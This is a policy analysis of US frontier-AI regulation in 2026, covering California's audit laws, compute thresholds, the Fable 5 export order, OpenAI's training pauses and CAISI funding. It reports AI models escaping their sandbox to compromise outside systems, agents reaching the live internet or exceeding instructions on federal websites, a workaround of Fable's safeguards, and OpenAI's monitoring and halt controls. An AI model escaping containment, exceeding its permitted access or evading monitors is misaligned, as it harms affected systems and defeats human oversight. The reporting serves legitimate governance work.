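California has passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating IVOs. AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. De Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the laws do not yet audit or ban any model.

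The order may still make sense, because if California had required audits immediately, developers would have had to hire from a profession with no agreed qualifications. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, partly because its standards depended on model size and took too little account of whether developers used their models in high-risk settings. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new rules, including a version of that bill's "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include state safety standards, independent testing through training, development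 and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legislature would have to turn them into law.

### What California still has to decide

Much of SB 53's effect depends on choices the state has yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies three: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should triage information about incidents.

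The report defends SB 53's basic approach. Governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early, but serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. The law is supposed to ease this problem by making developers disclose evidence that later laws can use. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims.

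So far, California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking them. A company can publish a framework without any outside test of whether it works, and the report says the state needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It also says California should make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people who worked on the report now have a direct stake in these questions. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

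The level of detail in frameworks is perhaps the most important of the three choices. A framework that describes the tests, the pass marks and the person who decides on release would give an auditor something definite to check. But it would also commit the developer to methods that may be outdated within months, and might help an attacker. California could get some of the benefit by having developers send a detailed version to the state and publish a shorter one, much as the EU code does.

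AEI also favors starting with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. This is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring an outside check, since an auditor's methods can change without a new law. The Carnegie report also treats SB 53 as a first step, and the governor's recommendations go beyond the law only a year after it passed.

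### Does 10^26 still identify the frontier?

All these duties depend on which models count. When California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major labs to follow soon. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI to pace AI development by measuring what models learn in training.

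SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter. A difference between what Kaplan and the law counted is therefore a less likely explanation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, now accounts for much of a model's ability, so if Anthropic had left it out, the true totals might be above the threshold. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

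The method of counting still matters for models near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model falls outside SB 53. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it six months later, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, even if it is only slightly better. Another developer might reach the same level of ability by training a small model on a larger model's answers. SB 53's counting rule does not clearly include the operations that produced those answers. The EU counts the production of synthetic training data, which should make this route harder to use.

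Anthropic is probably still a covered developer under SB 53. A company qualifies once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its largest models exceeded this threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model, and the rules on catastrophic risk and incidents also refer to frontier models. A covered developer could therefore release a very capable model below the threshold with no legal duty to report on it. It would probably publish something anyway, as most leading developers do, but the law was meant to make publication mandatory.

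The law does not apply at all to a developer whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 operations. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gave the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold, although CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in September 2028. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 gave Anthropic roughly a threefold gain, which would be much faster than that rate. A fixed threshold would miss powerful new models while still covering older, less efficient ones.

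California cannot adjust its threshold quickly. Its Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, though the Parliament or the member states can block the change.

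The simplest fix is to lower the threshold, which would cover more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November that a proposed 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller companies. That cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan disclosed four days later that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were less than ten times above the cutoff, which weakens the comparison. A revenue test like California's could also protect small companies, though it would exempt a lab with a dangerous model and little revenue.

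### What would a capability trigger need?

OpenAI and several of the bills' drafters want the law to depend on what a model can do. Legislators would then have to choose how to measure that, and the easiest measures to collect are poor guides to how dangerous a model is.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is one candidate. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use loss and other measurements to set common limits. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

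Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The companies measured loss on different data, and the index scores came from different test settings, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a law based on loss would have ranked o3 below GPT-4.5, which it outperformed. It would also have encouraged developers to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns could bring its own alignment risks.

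Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes. A legal trigger based on these measures would need at least a published set of tests, a score at which the duties begin, and rules on how hard the tester must try to bring out a model's abilities. Without rules on effort, a developer could stay below the score by testing badly. Somebody would also need the authority to change the tests as models began to solve all of them.

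Capability thresholds can also be circular, because a regulator can't know whether a model meets the threshold until someone has tested it, but the duty to test may begin only once the model has met the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the related risk of setting the threshold so broadly that fairly benign models face unnecessary rules.

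A two-stage rule would deal with much of this. Any developer training a model above, say, 10^25 operations would run a short standard set of tests, and only models that scored highly would face an audit or a full review. Compute would then determine who gets tested, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. A small developer with a harmless model would pay only for the tests. The EU already has part of this structure. The Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or reach, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present systemic risks. However, the Commission could still miss such a model below 10^25 unless somebody brought it to its attention.

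### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could preempt the state laws, meaning pass a federal law that displaces them, but its attempts so far have failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges to block the laws.

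The main proposal in 2026 was the Great American AI Act draft. For three years after enactment, it would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft under that name. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

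Supporters of preemption worry that developers will have to follow fifty sets of state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for a single national statute that preempts state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The patchwork is still small for frontier developers, and New York amended its law partly to match California's. The case for preemption would be stronger if California adopted its own testing standards and shutdown power while Illinois kept a separate audit.

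The three states have prepared for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster, each allows a state agency to recognize federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them also violates state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Illinois judged the act's IVO review strict enough, a developer might need only one outside review.

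These clauses would make it harder to argue that a federal law had displaced the state laws by implication, because a developer could comply with both. They would not help against a federal law that expressly canceled state rules.

An express override could leave a gap in audit requirements if it took effect before federal reviews began. Suppose a federal law suspended the state laws for three years from 1 January 2027, but its outside reviews took as long to begin as they might under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire a reviewer. For the first 21 of the 36 months, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement, and federal law would not yet require an audit in its place. Congress could avoid this by suspending each state duty only when the matching federal one began.

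## What happens when AI development or release is stopped?

None of the three state laws lets officials take a model off the market. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to do so, and OpenAI later halted some of its own training twice. Neither event was the pause that FLI called for in 2023. Halts differ in who decides on them and what has to happen before work can resume.

| Kind of halt | What starts it? | What ends it? | Who can check it? |
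|---|---|---|---|
| General pause | A law, a treaty or an agreement among developers | A date, or a condition that developers must meet | Governments, if they can see what data centers at home and abroad are doing |
| Halt after a failed review | One model fails a required assessment | The developer fixes the problem and the model passes | The reviewer |
| A company's own halt | Staff notice a problem | The company decides that it has fixed the problem | Usually nobody outside the company |
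| Emergency order | An official decides that the danger is urgent | The official lifts the order, the order expires or a court overturns it | A court, if someone sues in time |

A halt that follows a failed review has the clearest conditions for ending, because the developer knows what it has to fix. But the review needs a standard for passing, and no US law sets one for frontier models, so an official who wants to stop a model has to use whatever other powers are available.

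### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had joined Anthropic before the launch in trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

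On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

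The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same things Fable had done in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

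Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't be enough to recall a model, since no developer can yet make a model immune to such workarounds. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new frontier releases. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

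On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

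When the model returned, the main change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding. Sexton complains that the administration never explained its decision or said what had made the model safe enough. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order prevented any harm.

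### Stopping a model without a procedure

The Commerce Department issued the Fable order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

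The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the user never gets the model's weights and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

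Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong overall while other officials worried about this particular failure, but nobody can tell without published findings.

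The order also changed what "voluntary" testing means. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary path to release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress (CAP), collects these events and notes that the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing of new models.

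CAP accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. Its concern is that officials can use such a power in secret to reward friends and punish enemies. For example, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. CAP therefore wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with three safeguards that would apply whatever legal authority the government used:

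- mandatory disclosure
- judicial review and access to the courts
- possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction

Disclosure would probably have helped most in the Fable case. Other developers could not tell from a private letter whether their own models had the same fault. Just Security suggests that the department could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to deal with it, and the chance that other models were vulnerable. Officials would have to leave out details that helped attackers, but they could still give their reasons.

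Judicial review would have helped only if it was fast. If the order had been a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing by 22 June, and the Commerce Secretary could have taken until 22 July to decide. The dispute would have ended before Anthropic could take its main objections to a judge. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, the order would have lapsed on the evening of 15 June unless the government had gone to court. A congressional override would be slower still and seems useful mainly against restrictions that last for months.

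The FRONTIER Act would also have required the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before acting, which looks difficult on the evidence Anthropic described. Under the Act, Fable 5 might therefore have stayed on the market, which people who think the order was a sensible precaution may see as a drawback.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The Fable order restricted access to finished models. A month later, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

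On 18 August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computing environments. So some work stopped for much longer than the two weeks reported in headlines, while other research resumed earlier under new controls.

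OpenAI used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training runs in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff have 30 minutes to confirm that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. Part of the system relies on reading a model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) noted that other research has found such reasoning doesn't always describe the model's motives accurately.

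The second pause began about a month later. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped that run. By 26 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools. The company said it would resume after confirming the fix and testing the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed on 1 October.

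*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. The company was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites.

OpenAI acknowledged flaws in its safety case, the structured argument that a training run was safe. The case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was running frontier training without live internet access and could cut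 off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

These pauses affected a stage of development that the Fable order did not, and OpenAI could act without waiting for a legal finding. But OpenAI also set the conditions for resuming and decided whether it had met them. The first pause had led to new controls meant to stop a single failure from giving a model internet access. The September incident suggests that an outside check before training resumed would have been worthwhile, although an outside reviewer might also have missed the gap.

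### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The obvious criticism is that outsiders can't rely on a promise to pause if the company can drop it when competition gets tougher, which is when the promise matters most. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's argument still has some merit, because a developer that paused alone might delay the most dangerous models by very little. But that would be a more persuasive argument for binding every developer than for letting each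 one keep its options open.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on pausing. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after accidentally receiving internet access. Meta had disclosed a similar incident, which it traced to a mistake by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Each company decided for itself whether its incident justified a halt.

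By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain the whole field.

### The case for a general pause

A general pause would give standards, reviewers and safety research time to catch up with the models. A moderately thorough audit can last until the next model is ready, and the FRONTIER Act might not require developers to hire a reviewer until September 2028. Without a pause, developers could release several generations of models before anyone outside the companies had a duty to examine them closely.

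*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that developers did not adopt the six-month pause FLI proposed in 2023. FLI itself thought its wider program would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would get competing companies to coordinate and would build political support for the rest of the program. In October 2025, FLI went further and organized a call to prohibit superintelligence.

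A pause in AI development may be more useful now than in 2019, because AI agents have made safety researchers faster. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thinks a year's pause when OpenAI's GPT-2 was new, in 2019, would have changed nothing, while six extra months today might be decisive. But the same agents speed up work on more capable models, so the argument depends on whether a pause could stop that work while safety research continued, and many experiments serve both purposes.

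Employees of frontier developers signed a more cautious letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. The 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

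In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signers made up only about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Mowshowitz supports preparing for a general slowdown, but thought it was premature to force one before the Hugging Face incident. He also favors making any developer that fails safety requirements pause its frontier training until it can meet them.

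### Could anyone verify a pause?

Many people's first objection is that some developers would cheat. A voluntary agreement would reward any company that kept training in secret. A law could punish such a company, but only if the government found out.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of chips, which is why FLI proposed tracking large pools of computing power. A government could require data centers above a certain size to register. It could also inspect them and compare their power use with the work they declare. More intrusive checks would use the tamper-evident logs and chip inspections that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their highest level of audit.

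More efficient training makes a pause harder to enforce. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. If better methods reached the same capability with a quarter of the operations, a developer would need only about 7,200 chips, which would be easier to spread across several sites. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the concern is not just theoretical. An inspector would have to watch ever smaller data centers, or accept that a pause covered only the largest runs.

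Foreign rivals are a harder problem, since an American law wouldn't bind them. In 2023 FLI replied that other countries couldn't catch up in six months, and that nobody would win by building a system they couldn't control. The first argument holds for a short pause if the lead is comfortable, but not for a pause of several years. The second persuades only governments that believe the danger is real.

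President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. According to Condon, he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". One suggestion in Mowshowitz's post is to start with an agreement between only the United States and China, and let their influence bring in other countries. That would simplify the negotiations, but each government would still need a way to inspect the other's data centers without exposing military or commercial secrets.

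Both governments would also face pressure at home. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A pause that threatened those expectations could lose political support long before the standards were ready.

### What would end a pause?

A pause on training does not stop companies from buying chips or finding better training methods. Suppose the computing power available for a single run doubles every eight months and training efficiency doubles every 16 months. After a two-year pause, a developer could use eight times as much computing power about 2.8 times as efficiently, which would give its next training run nearly 23 times the effective computing power of its last. Without a pause, developers would probably have built several models in between and learned from the problems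 in each.

A government could deal with this by letting training resume in steps, with a limit on each new run. It could also restrict the growth of data centers during the pause. Both options would require inspections to continue after the pause formally ended, so the pause would become a more permanent system of control. Supporters may be happy with that, but they should say so at the start.

People also disagree about what developers would have to show before resuming. The first check in OpenAI's proposal for common limits would focus on how well people can monitor a model. But the company has not decided where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

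Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that ordinary security and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, a developer could pass OpenAI's monitoring check and still be far from safe. Someone who thinks misuse is the main danger might accept the same check. This disagreement about the risk makes it hard to agree in advance on when a halt should end.

Ending a pause on a fixed date avoids an argument over when to lift it, but developers can just wait for the date. Ending it when a safety condition is met gives them a reason to work on safety, but the pause could last indefinitely if nobody can meet the condition, or end too soon if the test is weak. A fixed term that legislators could renew might be a reasonable compromise. They would have to defend each extension, and if they could not agree on one, the pause would end rather than become permanent.

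Congress has not enacted a general pause. Lawmakers are promoting the FRONTIER Act, which would grant a narrower emergency power, and an "AI Kill Switch" bill. CAP describes both bills as early attempts to work out how to restrict dangerous models. On international limits, OpenAI says in its September policy agenda that it will advocate compatible approaches to measuring capabilities and managing risk, and develop voluntary industry standards whether or not governments support them.

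## What do the government AI institutes do, and what would more money buy?

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it could not issue or lift the order that led Anthropic to take the model offline. Its job is to find out what AI models can do and tell the rest of the government. Congress gave it no more than $10 million for that work in fiscal 2026.

### The work itself

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Most of CAISI's tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the cost of those tasks, which it sorted into four kinds of work: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations, and sharing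 the results with agencies, companies and foreign standards bodies.

To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, specialists first have to work out which steps are hard, then write tasks that resemble those steps without giving away a recipe. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with agencies that already have the expertise, such as the Department of Energy. Running the tests also takes skill. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so testers have to try several set-ups to find the model's best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a model may get the right answer by brute force or fail because the question was faulty.

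CAISI also examines foreign models for propaganda and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker can trigger. Its standards work covers questions that testing can't answer, such as how to design a secure government data center or respond to an AI incident.

UK AISI, set up inside Britain's science ministry in 2023, does similar work. It has published free software for running evaluations and funded outside research on keeping AI under control. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have institutes too. In November 2024, several of these countries joined the United States, Britain and the EU in forming an international network to compare testing methods.

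Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has its own statute. As IFP notes, the Action Plan only says that agencies "should" carry out its recommendations, so CAISI's tasks aren't legally binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused CAISI on national security and foreign AI in June 2025 without new legislation, and a later secretary could change its mandate again.

### How many people does $10 million pay for?

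Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. IFP's figure is $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that CAISI received for fiscal 2025 and 2026. That period is over, so CAISI's budget has probably returned to about $10 million unless something has replaced the loan. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million.

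IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical expert, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits, facilities and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per expert. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 experts if CAISI spends the money on nothing else. After IFP's allowances for overhead, outside contracts and computing, it pays for about 22 people, including managers and support staff. Those 22 would have to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, Chinese models, standards and briefings for the rest of the government.

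The table uses the same arithmetic to show how many staff each budget under discussion could support. CAISI's actual headcount may differ, since it can also borrow people from other agencies.

| Annual budget | What the figure is | Experts, if all the money went on them | Total staff, after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 28 | 22 |
| $20 million | Level in the House Science Committee's bill | 57 | 44 |
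| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 240 | 185 |
| $100 million | Level in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew | 285 | 220 |

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave CAISI the same share of government spending that Britain gives UK AISI. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same however large the government's budget is. The $84 million estimate is much closer to Britain's actual spending, but this is weaker evidence than an independent match would be, because IFP compared its estimates with UK AISI's staffing when it drew them up.

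### What would $84 million buy?

IFP gives a cost for each of the four kinds of work. The other rows below are based on its percentages. Overhead is 10 percent of staff costs. Contracts are 10 percent of staff and overhead costs combined, and computing is 8 percent of that total.

| Part of the equipped center | Cost per year | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
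| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | About $12.7 million | 36 |
| Extra overhead | About $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | About $7.1 million | – |
| Computing | About $5.7 million | – |

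With a budget of $26 million, CAISI would already run the core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for weapons and cyber risks. It would also set baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. With $84 million, it could run more tests and run them more often. It could also help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, and help set up a center where banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could fix the same weakness.

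So a good part of the extra $58 million would go to intelligence, standards and coordination. These may well be worth funding, but if the main reason to give CAISI more money is to get frontier models tested before release, it matters how much of the money would go to testing.

Suppose a thorough test of one model takes eight people six weeks, or about one person-year of work. The 39 people in the monitoring and evaluation group could then test about 39 models a year if they did nothing else. On a $10 million budget with a staff of 22, the same share would be four or five people, enough to test four or five models a year. Under OpenAI's proposal, which lets a model go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, this difference in staffing would determine whether most models got tested at all.

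IFP's $84 million estimate covers the tasks in the Action Plan, which rely on developers' agreement. A law that required an evaluation before every major release would add deadlines, appeals and repeat tests of modified models. CAISI would also need spare staff for busy months, so $84 million could be too little for mandatory review.

IFP also assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, and that their builders can move to other work in the meantime. This seems optimistic. Tests stop being useful once every new model passes them, and a new kind of model may need a new kind of test. If CAISI had to keep rebuilding its tests, it could not move the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the largest item in the budget, to other work. However, IFP calls its staffing for work on backdoors and attacks conservative, because people outside government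 can do much of that work.

### Why does another estimate run higher?

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger body called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The five-year total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for IFP's equipped center.

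The two plans need similar numbers of experts. The Federation's plan has 80 to 150 technical staff, and IFP's budget implies about 150 people in its four main groups. At IFP's cost per person, the Federation's technical staff would cost $28 million to $53 million a year, well under half of the Federation plan's operating budget.

The Federation's most distinctive expense is a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the model itself. A foreign government might try to steal those weights, or the nuclear weapons data that some tests would use. The Federation therefore wants a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It cites an analysis concluding that neither existing data centers nor AI labs are secure enough, so building the facility would take new research as well as construction.

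The facility would not need much computing power. The Federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. A secure facility would let CAISI do the deeper white-box checks in Brundage and colleagues' scheme without relying on the developer's computers. The Federation warns that without one, the risk of theft would be too high for CAISI+ to host models' internals.

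The plan also gives CAISI+ duties that IFP's center lacks. The director of CAISI+ would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, with the authority to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. CAISI+ would also fund basic research on keeping AI reliable and under control.

IFP's $84 million seems reasonable for an institute that runs regular tests through a developer's interface and provides standards and advice. An institute that had to inspect weights on its own machines would need something closer to the Federation's budget. The Federation suggests starting with existing Energy Department facilities, which could delay some of the cost.

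### How Congress sets the budget

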